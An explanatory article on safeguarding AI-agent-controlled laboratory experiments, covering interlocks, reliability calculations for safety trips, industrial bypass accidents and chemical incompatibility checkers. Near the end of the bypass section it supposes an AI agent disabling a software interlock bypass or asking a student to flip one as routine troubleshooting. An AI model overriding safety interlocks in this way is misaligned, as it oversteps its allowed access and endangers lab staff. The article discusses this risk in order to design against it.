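# Engineered interlocks and AI hazard judgment in AI-controlled physical experiments

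## How does an AI agent come to control a physical experiment, and what can go wrong?

AI systems now choose laboratory experiments and operate the equipment. The system is often an agent, a language model that plans steps and issues commands through software tools. In a laboratory, those tools control pumps, heaters, robot arms and analytical instruments, so a bad decision can burn someone, release a toxic gas or wreck an expensive machine. Laboratories have two broad ways to prevent such accidents. They can install engineered safeguards that act on fixed conditions regardless of the model's output, such as a switch that cuts a heater's power above a certain temperature. They can also rely on the model to recognise danger and refrain from acting. A laboratory that wants to leave an agent unattended overnight has to know how far it can trust each method.

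Accidents are a different problem from misuse. In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a user's malicious intent from unintended consequences, in which pursuing a harmless goal involves dangerous steps. Accidents caused by a blocked cooling pipe or a wrongly labelled bottle fall into the second category.

The usual setting is a self-driving laboratory, which is automated equipment joined to software that chooses the next experiment from earlier results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) treats this feedback loop as the defining feature, so a robot that repeats a fixed script all night is only automation. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. *AutoLabs* (2026), a paper on a more recent system, describes Coscientist, a similar system from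 2023 in which a planner built on GPT-4 broke a synthesis goal into steps, looked up the hardware documentation and sent commands to liquid handlers and remote "cloud" laboratories. Many self-driving laboratories still use a statistical optimiser and no language model. An agent can also run a single instrument for a person who picks every experiment.

### The path of a command

In a hypothetical setup, an AI agent controls a small chemistry bench. A glass reactor sits on an electric heater, and coolant runs through a jacket, a hollow wall around the vessel, to carry heat away. Syringe pumps feed in the reagents, and a robot arm fetches vials. Leftover liquid drains through a tube into a waste bottle that several experiments share. A researcher types an instruction to find the temperature between 40 and 80 °C that gives the most product.

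The agent first writes a plan in words, such as pumping in two reagents, heating them to 60 °C, holding for an hour, taking a sample, and rinsing the reactor to waste. It then turns each step into a tool call, a structured request with a function name and its arguments, such as `set_temperature(60)`. Device software translates the call into the message format that the heater's manufacturer uses. Inside the heater, a controller (a small computer running a feedback loop) repeatedly compares the thermometer reading with the setpoint and adjusts the power. The heating element is the actuator, the part that does the physical work. Readings return to the agent by the same path, and the agent uses them to choose its next step.

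Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe a working version in Toronto, where an agent ran an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent's own process first checks a request against limits that a researcher has approved. A backend server then confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project, and a device service checks that the instrument is free, the queue has room and the measurement method is on an approved list. The vendor's software, on the instrument's own computer, starts a run only after these checks pass. In the first 52 minutes of a real campaign, this chain produced twelve automatic refusals. One blocked an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had switched on agent execution.

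These checks confirm that someone authorised the request and that the instrument is ready for it. That may be enough for measuring samples on a prepared plate, but on the reactor bench, the same checks would allow a request that overheats the vessel unless someone had added a temperature limit.

A laboratory can place safeguards at three points in an AI-controlled experiment. First, it can review the plan before anything runs. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer that uses language models to compare a proposed synthesis with local records of reagents and equipment, then approve it, reject it or escalate it to a person. Second, the laboratory can check each command just before the hardware receives it. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the science reporter 张 (2026) describes Google's VERID framework for liquid-handling robots, which keeps a continually updated digital model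 of the bench and uses it to look for collisions, pipettes drawing up air and unsuitable containers. Third, the laboratory can install a device that senses temperature, pressure or flow and intervenes independently of any plan or command. A laboratory that uses software checks still needs physical safeguards. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) presents a software gate but still requires compliance with the rules on device interlocks, along with institutional approval and on-site training.

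An interlock is an engineered mechanism that prevents or stops an action when a fixed condition no longer holds. For example, a contact on the reactor's shield stops the robot arm when someone opens the shield. A trip is an automatic move to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start; for example, coolant must be flowing before the heater can turn on. Learned hazard judgment is a trained model's assessment of whether a plan, command or scene is dangerous.

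A hazard is a possible source of harm, meaning injury or damage. A bottle of bleach is a hazard even when it harms nobody. A demand is an occasion when a safeguard must act to prevent harm. For example, if the coolant stops during a reaction that gives off heat, the vessel overheats unless something cuts the heater and stops the feed. Engineers rate a safeguard by how often it fails when a demand occurs.

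The safe state is a condition in which the equipment can rest without causing harm. On this bench, that means the heater is off, the feed pumps are stopped and the coolant is still running. A switch that cuts all power would be a poor design because it would also stop the coolant. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) built software that halts an experiment when a command breaks a rule. They warn that halting can be dangerous if it leaves a robot arm holding a volatile substance, since a person may bump into the arm.

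*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, gives the idea a mathematical form. Let x be the state of the laboratory: its temperatures, pressures, positions and materials. Each safety requirement j becomes a function h_j(x) that is zero or positive when the laboratory meets the requirement. The safe set is then

S = {x : h_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j}.

A limit of 90 °C, for instance, becomes h(x) = 90 − T, where T is the temperature in the vessel. The definition is exact, but using it correctly depends on accurate values in x. If a bottle is mislabeled, x is wrong, and the software will classify the bench as inside the safe set when it is outside.

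### Four faults on one bench

Here are four ways for the bench to go wrong.

1. The agent sets the heater to 180 °C. The solvent boils at 82 °C, but the heater can reach 300 °C and accepts the number.
2. A technician has put the wrong label on a reagent bottle. The agent has the pump deliver the correct volume of the wrong substance.
3. The agent rinses the reactor with acid and sends the rinse to the shared waste bottle, where an earlier experiment left bleach. Acid and bleach together give off chlorine, a poisonous gas.
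4. Debris blocks the cooling line in the middle of a reaction that gives off heat. Every command was correct, and the vessel heats up anyway.

All the commands in these stories are valid code. The function exists, the argument has the right type, and the device accepts the value. *Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a command that is correct as code and one that is safe to carry out the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", and attributes it to language models learning patterns in text without a grounded understanding of physical processes. That may well explain a setpoint of 180 °C, but it explains less of the rest, because even a planner with perfect knowledge of chemistry would fail with the mislabelled bottle and the blocked line.

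People made this kind of mistake before language models did. The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia automates organic chemistry with robot arms, which its researchers control with short Python scripts. Wattoo and colleagues report that the glass door of a dosing device there has broken because a programmer forgot the line that opens it. If a different line is missing, the arm fails to collect a vial from the device, and the next vial crashes into it. The problem seems to lie in commands themselves, because a command describes what one device should do and leaves out the state of everything around it.

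Zhang and colleagues show that the same command can be sound or unsound depending on the reagent batch. In their example, a published reaction calls for a 120.5 mL syringe transfer of a magnesium reagent. If the batch on the shelf has a concentration of 0.48 moles per litre, the syringe delivers 0.058 moles and the plan is sound. At 0.20 moles per litre, it delivers 0.024 moles, about 42% of the target, and the plan should not go ahead. If the batch certificate omits the concentration, the amount delivered is unknown, and a person should find out the concentration before the run. Too little reagent would probably only make the synthesis fail, but a batch stronger than its label would put too much reagent in the vessel.

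Limits built into each device catch some of these problems. The Hein Lab's hotplate lets users set a maximum safe temperature, and such a limit would stop the 180 °C request. But Wattoo and colleagues point out that these limits cannot cover interactions between devices. An arm whose firmware rejects coordinates in the floor may still hit another arm. The acid and bleach pose the same problem, since the pump and bottle work properly and bleach is fairly benign until it is mixed with the acid.

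A device may also fail to carry out a valid command without reporting the failure. In tests of RABIT, one cheap robot arm skipped a move it could not compute, without reporting an error. If the skipped move was a detour around an obstacle, the arm goes straight to the next position and hits the obstacle. For reasons like these, the literature surveyed in *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) treats safety as a property of software, hardware, materials, people and procedures together. A better model would presumably send fewer dangerous commands, but it still could not detect a kinked hose that no sensor reports.

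### Without a person at the bench

A chemist at the bench would probably catch some of these faults without being told to look for them, because the solvent boils too hard, a label looks odd or the waste bottle smells. Few of these signs appear in a written protocol. *Safe-SDL* observes that conventional laboratory safety assumes a person who can notice and step in. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (2025), a policy review, likewise describes a system built around trained researchers who are responsible for their own and their colleagues' safety.

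Self-driving laboratories remove that person, at least for some hours. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots grind, bake and scan powders through the night. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work and alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can log in from bed and look through the cameras. In the Toronto campaign, the agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 samples for measurement.

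The robots are poor substitutes for human observers. In most of these workflows, robot handling runs open-loop, meaning that the robot moves without checking in real time whether its motions worked, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025). *PREVENT* (2025) notes that laser rangefinders and force sensors do not let a mobile robot detect small hazards such as stray vials, contaminated gloves and spills. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a mobile robot's lithium batteries could make a nearby fire more severe.

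Keeping people out of the laboratory also protects them, since a student at home cannot breathe the chlorine. The policy review adds that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most chemical incidents, though not of biological ones, since an escaped organism can multiply. The person at the bench was also never a very reliable safeguard. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* (2021) cites more than 260 accidents in US chemical laboratories since 2001, most of them with casualties. Nobody knows how often an attentive chemist catches a fault in time, so it is hard to know how much protection is lost when the chemist is absent. The laboratory now has to provide that protection deliberately, and *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (2026) accordingly calls for formal safety cases and documented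 limits where robots operate unattended.

### The record of accidents

Few incidents in self-driving laboratories are public as of December 2026. In their review *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025, Leong and colleagues warn of potential accidents that "range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". They compare these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies, and argue that safety must become a top priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes.

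Near misses probably outnumber accidents. The safety office of the University of California, Santa Barbara, counts any incident that could escalate into an accident as a near miss, including equipment failures and unexpected chemical reactions (*Close Call/Near Miss Reporting*). Some of the jams and spills that wake students at the A-Lab would qualify. No public count of them seems to exist.

The clearest first-hand accounts of accidents come from the Hein Lab. Dosing-device doors were broken there, and a researcher told Wattoo and colleagues about collisions in which they had driven a robot arm into nearby equipment. Human errors, mostly in code, caused these accidents, and no AI agent was involved.

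So short a list is weak evidence of safety. Accidents may be rare, or they may be so minor that laboratories just replace the broken glass. Even conventional laboratories had no authoritative database of accidents and near misses when *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* was published. Some laboratories have also given up instruments that might have recorded problems. The Berlinguette Lab, for example, stopped using safety sensors because they could malfunction and raise frequent false alarms. Without counts of accidents and experiments, nobody can calculate an accident rate for agents or compare it with the rate for people. Evidence about safeguards therefore has to come from faults that researchers introduce deliberately and from older industries that have counted equipment failures for decades.

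## How does a safety instrumented system work, and how reliable is it?

Chemical plants have used automatic shutdowns on dangerous equipment for decades, and their engineers have a standard way to estimate how often a shutdown will fail. A safety instrumented system performs the shutdown. Its sensors, logic and final elements are separate from normal control and bring the process to a safe state. Each job the system does, such as cutting the heater when a reactor gets too hot, is a safety instrumented function. The reactor bench needs only one small function of this kind, but it has the same three parts as a refinery's shutdown system, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail in the same way.

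### The over-temperature trip

Suppose the trip acts at 81 °C, just below the solvent's boiling point of 82 °C. A limit above the boiling point would be little use at normal pressure, because the liquid would stay near 82 °C until most of it had boiled away. The sensor is a thermocouple in the vessel, a junction of two metals whose voltage changes with temperature. The logic solver is a small relay module that compares the reading with the limit. The final element is a contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the heater's power cable, with extra contacts that stop the feed pumps. When the reading passes 81 °C, the module cuts the current to the contactor's coil, a spring pulls the contacts apart, and the heater loses power. The coolant pump has its own supply and keeps running. The heater stays off until a person resets the trip.

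The function fails if its sensor, logic solver or final element fails. For reliable, independent parts, *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) adds the three probabilities of failure, plus another term if losing something shared, such as the power supply, would disable the whole function. The final element is often the least reliable part. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a pressure trip whose rates of hidden dangerous failures are 1 per million hours for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for the valve, which therefore accounts for 73% of the total. The whitepaper describes these figures as hypothetical but close to those in a published data handbook.

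In a fail-safe design, likely faults put the equipment in its safe state. The contactor needs current to stay closed, so a broken wire, a blown fuse or a dead relay module stops the heater. A switch that needed current to open could not open after the same faults, and nobody would know until the vessel overheated. The safe state depends on the equipment. On the bench, the reagent feed valve should close when it loses power, and the coolant valve should open. Fail-safe design doesn't cover every fault. Contacts can weld together, and a thermocouple can slip out of the vessel and measure the room air instead. The bench keeps working normally after either fault.

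Separation from normal control matters because the failure of a shared part can both cause the emergency and disable the protection. If the heater's controller and the trip use the same thermometer, and it starts to read 30 °C too low, the controller will overheat the vessel and the trip will not act. In Lundteigen and Rausand's storage tank example of the usual arrangement, the control system regulates filling, and the safety system has its own level sensor, logic solver and shutdown valve. On the bench, the agent's commands should not be able to change the trip's limit, operate its relay or reset it.

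Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, apply this to a hypothetical AI-controlled robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel, where it might hit the walls or the stored material. They surround the robot with cat's whiskers, thin feelers that press microswitches on contact, opening relays that cut power to the propellers. They consider it unfeasible at present to make a safety claim for the robot's machine-learning parts, so the safety claim rests entirely on the whiskers and relays. This guard cannot steer the robot around an obstacle, but it is simple enough that an engineer can say with some confidence how often it will fail.

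Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how to design such systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries. The current IEC 61511 documents (IEC, 2026) still include the 2016 edition of Part 1 with a 2017 amendment. The published edition of IEC 61508 is still the second (IEC, 2010), which replaced the 1998 original. IEC closed voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The third edition clarifies how artificial intelligence fits its scope, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest. It is therefore unlikely to give laboratories a way to rate a language model as a safeguard.

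### Laboratory versions

Most laboratories already have simple interlocks, though few would call them safety instrumented systems. A thermal cut-out is often a disc of two bonded metals that snaps into a different shape at a set temperature and opens a circuit, so one part serves as sensor, logic solver and final element. A gas detector can close a valve on the gas cylinder as well as sound an alarm. The contact on the reactor's shield is also a simple interlock, a door switch.

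Laser interlocks close a shutter or cut the laser's power when someone opens the laboratory door, and X-ray cabinet interlocks similarly cut the high-voltage supply. A radioactive source is harder to protect against because nobody can switch it off. The final element has to move the source back into its shield, ideally by spring or gravity so that the movement needs no power. Software is a poor replacement for such hardware, as the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine showed in the 1980s.

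### How often does a trip fail?

Some failures are harmless, such as a broken wire that stops the heater needlessly. Others are dangerous, but the device's own diagnostics report them and someone can repair them within hours. The calculation mostly concerns dangerous undetected failures, such as the welded contacts. These stay hidden until a demand occurs or someone runs a proof test, a deliberate check that the function still works. For the bench, a technician could warm the thermocouple past 81 °C and confirm that the heater loses power.

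Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ the time between proof tests. If λ is constant, the chance that the trip has failed by time t after a good test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the number is small. This chance starts at zero, reaches λτ just before the next test, and averages half of that. A demand may come at any moment in the interval, so

PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

If a trip has λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested every year, or 8,760 hours, its PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, so it would fail in roughly one demand out of 114. If the same trip is tested every five years, its PFD is 0.044, or roughly one failure in 23 demands.

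A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of such probabilities. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee reproduce the bands below from the standard. The hourly rates apply to functions that have to act often. The risk reduction factor in the last column is 1 / PFD, so it applies only where PFD does.

| SIL | PFD | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
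| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Based on its PFD, the trip falls in the SIL 2 band if it is tested yearly and in the SIL 1 band if it is tested every five years. To qualify for a SIL, it must also meet the standards' requirements for the design process and for how many hardware faults the function must survive.

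A PFD is also the average fraction of time for which the function is unavailable, so a PFD of 0.0088 means about 77 hours a year. That average is a little misleading, because the trip works all the time in most years but may be out of action for months in a rare bad one. Using the same failure rate, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly tests would pass, on average, before one revealed a failure. A laboratory with a single trip could therefore test it every year for decades and never find a fault, while a site with 25 trips would find one about every second year. Failure rates have to come from large industrial datasets because a good record on one bench is very weak evidence of reliability.

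The formula also assumes that each proof test finds every hidden fault. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) drops this assumption and includes faults that only a real demand reveals. For example, a technician who tests the trip by pressing a "test" button on the relay module would not discover that the thermocouple has slipped out of the vessel. If the yearly test finds 90% of dangerous faults and the other 10% stay hidden until a full overhaul after ten years, the PFD is 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088, or about 0.017, and the trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

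### Adding a second channel

One improvement is to add a second, identical trip, so that either one can stop the heater. If the two fail independently, their combined average PFD is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.0001. This is a third higher than the product of their individual average PFDs, 0.0088² or about 0.00008, because the probability that each trip has failed peaks at the same time, just before the next test.

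Identical channels do not fail independently, though. Both thermocouples may sit in the same pocket of the vessel, or one technician may set both limits wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers usually handle common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of dangerous failures that hit both channels at once. For two channels,

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

With β = 5%, the independent part is 0.00009 and the shared part is 0.00044, for a total of about 0.0005. More than four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A slightly simpler formula in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives nearly the same result.

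The second channel still makes the function about 16 times more reliable and brings its PFD into the SIL 3 band. A third identical channel would add almost nothing, since the 0.00044 would remain. Money is better spent on lowering β, for example by using a different type of sensor in a different part of the vessel. The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%. At 10%, the PFD would be about 0.001. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derived beta factors from operating experience in a project for the petroleum industry. No comparable collection seems to exist for laboratory equipment.

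Two channels also cause more false alarms, because a fault in either one can stop the experiment. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that these spurious trips interrupt production and that stopping and restarting can create hazards. People may also lose patience and remove the sensors, as the Berlinguette Lab did. A common compromise is to use three channels, two of which must trip to stop the heater. With the same numbers, this arrangement has a PFD of about 0.0007, and a single faulty thermocouple can't stop an overnight run by itself.

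### When the agent causes the demands

These calculations depend on how often the trip has to act. IEC 61511 classes a safety function as low-demand if demands come no more than once a year and high-demand if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Process plants mostly have low-demand functions, because an ordinary control system handles daily operation and the safety system acts only when that fails. Machinery tends to have high-demand or continuous functions. A self-driving laboratory probably has both kinds, since a reactor trip may sit idle for years while the interlock on the robot's door acts ten times a day.

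For a low-demand function, the accident rate is the PFD multiplied by the demand rate. Suppose a blocked cooling line or a broken heater controller would make the bench overheat once in ten years. With a PFD of 0.0088, the accident rate is 0.00088 a year, or about one accident in 1,100 years.

Suppose an agent takes over and, ten times a year, chooses a setpoint or feed rate that would overheat the vessel. If the laboratory repairs the trip after an accident, each hidden fault can cause at most one accident, so accidents cannot be more frequent than dangerous failures of the trip, which occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 57 years. With ten demands a year, the accident rate is close to that ceiling and nearly 20 times what it was before the agent took over. Multiplying the demand rate by the trip's average probability of failure on demand gives 0.088 accidents a year, or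 one in 11 years. This is too high because frequent demands expose hidden faults, which are then repaired.

The trip's rating also changes. With yearly tests, it was in the SIL 2 band as a low-demand function, but as a high-demand function, its rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour puts it in SIL 1. IEC 61511 also permits a low-demand SIL 2 function to rely on a single channel, while a high-demand SIL 2 function must still work after one hardware fault. An agent can push the trip into the high-demand category in a week without any change to the hardware.

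For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 permits either the PFD or the hourly rate and does not explain how to choose between them. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also classed a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests. The simple multiplication above starts to exceed the ceiling at that same point.

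Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee show that a design team that keeps using the PFD when demands are frequent may have to test the system far more often. In their example, a trip opens a valve to send gas to a flare, with a mechanical relief device behind it, and the whole arrangement must fail less than once in 10,000 years. At two demands a year, the trip needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) and about four tests a year. At 20 demands a year, it needs a PFD of 0.0005 (SIL 3) and 36 tests a year. A target ten times stricter would raise that to 359 tests. They call such frequent testing unrealistic and warn that it would wear out the devices. They suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests, alongside regular proof tests.

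Trips caused by an agent could count in the same way, but only if the laboratory records what happened each time. If the agent lowers its own setpoint a second after the temperature passes the limit, the vessel cools whether or not the contactor opened, so the cooling alone doesn't show that the contactor worked.

Frequent demands may also raise the failure rate itself. Anderson and Dennis want demands on their robot's guard to be rare, because frequent ones would wear out the components or encourage the operator to ignore or disable it. On the bench, an agent that explores reactions at 80 °C would set off the trip whenever the temperature overshot by a degree. It would be better to stop the agent at a separate, lower limit, so that the trip rarely has to act. Someone should also investigate every trip, since frequent trips mean that the original estimate no longer applies to the bench.

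### What a trip cannot do

A trip responds only to what its sensor measures. The thermocouple does not detect chlorine in the shared waste bottle or the wrong reagent in the feed line, unless the mistake heats the vessel. Even a PFD of zero would not change this, because the PFD covers only demands that the sensor can detect.

The system also acts late. A thermocouple in a thick glass pocket takes time to warm up, and during a steady temperature rise its reading lags by roughly the rate of rise multiplied by its response time. Suppose the bench switches to a solvent that boils at 150 °C, and the limit is 120 °C. If the vessel heats at 10 °C per minute and the response time is one minute, the liquid is already near 130 °C when the reading reaches 120 °C. The heater's metal then keeps releasing heat after the power is off. Engineers therefore have to set the limit low enough to allow for the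 delay, but for a very fast reaction, a limit that low may rule out the experiment.

Finally, in some situations a trip cannot reach a safe state. Once a reaction makes heat faster than the coolant removes it, cutting the heater and the feed leaves the hot mixture in the vessel. A valve's safe position may also depend on the circumstances. At a plastics factory in Illinois, an interlock kept a valve closed for good reason, but operators needed it open in certain emergencies.

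### Formosa Plastics, 2004

The factory belonged to Formosa Plastics and made polyvinyl chloride (PVC) from vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, in heated, pressurised reactors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), describes an interlock that held each reactor's bottom valve closed when the pressure was above 10 psi. But if a reaction overheated, operators were supposed to open that valve and connect the reactor to an empty one, which would relieve the pressure without venting vinyl chloride outdoors. The interlock would have prevented this, so Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had added a bypass. An operator could disconnect the valve's air hose and attach an emergency hose, which opened the valve at any pressure.

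On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning one reactor and had to drain it from the floor below. He apparently went to the wrong reactor, the one in the same position in another group of four. That reactor was full and at about 70 psi, so the interlock kept its valve closed. The investigators concluded that he probably thought the valve was broken, and he used the emergency hose to open it. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. Five workers died and three were severely injured.

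The interlock worked as designed, so its failure rate was irrelevant. The bypass was easy to use and left no trace. The rules required a supervisor's permission for a bypass, but no supervisor had to be present, and operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. The operator would have had to climb the stairs to check a reactor's state.

The companies had been warned about the bypass before the explosion. A hazard review in 1992 recommended that a supervisor witness each bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key, but nobody did either. About 60 days before the explosion, another operator at the same plant used the emergency hose to open the wrong reactor. Formosa then set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design, but its staff were still discussing designs when the reactor exploded three weeks after that date.

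The plant also had a water-spray system that gas detectors could activate. It did not start in the section where the release happened, and investigators never found out why. The spray probably would not have prevented the explosion anyway, since the building was enclosed and vinyl chloride hardly dissolves in water. Maintenance staff could disable the gas detection with a toggle switch, and only the position of the switch showed that it was off.

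### Bayer CropScience, 2008

At Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater used hot solvent to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide that gives off heat as it decomposes. At about 135 °C, methomyl broke down as fast as it entered. In a cooler vessel it would accumulate, and heating the mixture could then set off a runaway reaction. Three permissives had to be met before the feed valve could open: the vessel had to be hot enough, its pressure low enough and its contents circulating.

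The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) reports that two of the three interlocks were disabled when the plant restarted in August 2008. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them were used to doing, and programmers working on a new control system had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* adds that managers had known of earlier bypasses. During the restart, valves were missing or broken, staff had not finished learning the new system, and methomyl stocks were running low, although management had set no deadline.

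Operators began feeding the nearly empty, unheated vessel at about 4 a.m. on 28 August. That evening it was still at 60 to 65 °C. At 6:38 p.m. the temperature began to rise by about 0.6 °C a minute, and by 10:24 it had reached 141 °C and was rising by more than 2 °C a minute. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. An operator switched the vessel to full cooling, which did not help, and sent two colleagues to look for a blocked vent. The vessel exploded at 10:33, and both colleagues died.

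The accident also shows the limits of measurement. The feed normally contained about 22% methomyl, but a solvent problem upstream had raised this to up to 40%. No instrument measured the concentration, and the pipework had no point where operators could take a sample. Laboratory results from an earlier stage showed too much methomyl, but the staff were busy with other faults and did not review them. A trip on high temperature would probably have come too late, since most of the methomyl was already in the vessel, whereas the temperature permissive would have kept it out.

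### What a bypass does to the rating

A PFD calculation normally assumes that the function is switched on. Suppose the two-channel trip on the reactor bench has a PFD of 0.0005, and someone bypasses it for one eight-hour shift a month while experiments continue. It is then off for 96 hours a year, or 1.1% of the time, which raises its PFD to about 0.0115 and lowers it from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Repairs also raise the PFD if the process keeps running without protection. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a two-channel system, hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the PFD, and month-long repairs under these conditions contribute 0.0015, more than 50 times as much.

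The usual advice is to require a written, time-limited permit for each bypass, watch the process more closely during the bypass and tell everyone affected. After the Illinois explosion, three other Formosa plants required a manager's signature, substitute safeguards and a new review every 24 hours. The Board thought such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would likely have prevented the explosion.

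Keys and passwords alone give weaker protection than they appear to. Bayer's temperature interlock had a password-protected bypass. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor valve had two locks, and two different people held the keys. In May 2005, the control-room operator handed the second key to an operator who was cleaning a reactor. That operator went to the wrong reactor, unlocked both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The locks were supposed to be independent checks, but the control-room operator never saw which reactor the second key would open.

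An AI agent could make the same mistake as the operator in Illinois. When a valve won't open and the agent's records list the vessel as empty, the agent may conclude that the valve is faulty. If the bypass is a software setting that the agent can change, the agent may change it as routine troubleshooting. If the bypass is a physical switch, the agent can still ask a student to flip it. The student needs to be able to refuse, and to check the vessel's actual pressure on a gauge that doesn't depend on the agent's records.

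## How do chemical incompatibility checkers work, and what do they miss?

An incompatibility checker is software that looks up known dangerous reactions between materials that are about to come into contact. It might stop the agent from rinsing acid into a waste bottle that contains bleach, which the temperature trip would not do. A laboratory can run the checker every time an agent asks to move a liquid, before any pump starts.

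The method dates back to at least 1980, when California's health department wrote a manual for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with a chart of 41 groups of chemicals, showing what could happen if members of any two groups mixed. The manual assigned about 1,650 substances to the groups, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet Development History*. In 1998, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) turned the chart into a free program, the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet. The 2013 version covered 5,200 substances, according to NOAA. NOAA and the EPA also offer CAMEO Chemicals, a free database for emergency responders that uses the same kind of lookup and covers thousands of hazardous substances, according to NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals*.

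### The lookup, step by step

Suppose the agent asks to send hydrochloric acid to a bottle that, according to the inventory, contains bleach.

1. The software matches each name to a substance. CAMEO Chemicals accepts a name, a CAS number (a chemical's unique registry number) or the number that appears on shipping labels. "Bleach" becomes sodium hypochlorite solution.
2. It retrieves each substance's reactive groups, which are categories of chemicals that tend to react alike because they have similar structures. NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* lists 68 of them, from acetals to water. Hydrochloric acid is a strong non-oxidising acid, and bleach is an oxidising agent.
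3. It finds the cell for those two groups in a matrix.
4. It returns the hazards in that cell. For acids and oxidising agents of these kinds, they include toxic chlorine gas.

The first step, assigning each chemical to a reactive group, is safer with a CAS number than with a name. *Use and Misuse of Chemical Reactivity Spreadsheets* (Quigley, Simmons and colleagues, 2005) points out that acetonitrile is also called methyl cyanide, so someone who knows little chemistry might group it with the cyanides instead of the nitriles.

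Many substances belong to several groups, and the software has to check every combination. If G(a) is the set of groups for substance a, and M(g, h) is the set of hazards in the cell for groups g and h, then the predicted hazards for a and b are

H(a, b) = the union of M(g, h) over every g in G(a) and every h in G(b).

Two substances with two groups each therefore need four lookups.

Sorting 6,000 chemicals into 68 groups reduces the number of pairs that need an entry from about 18 million, many with no data behind them, to 2,278. But the predictions for a whole group are then based on the behaviour of a few members. *CRW 2.0* describes how Johnson and Farr revised the matrix around 2007, when it had 43 groups. They chose four to ten representative compounds for each group and searched the literature for hazardous reactions, but did no experiments. Two documented reactions were usually enough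 to mark a pair of groups as hazardous. They also kept older warnings that they could not document, unless they found a compelling reason to remove them. Of the 540 pairs with a listed hazard, 297 had a citation for at least one hazard.

The matrix is therefore cautious about known reactions, but an empty cell is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The Worksheet labels such a pair "No known hazardous reaction". AIChE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet* expresses confidence in that result for two chemicals, but tells users to also read the individual datasheets and warns that a third chemical can change the outcome.

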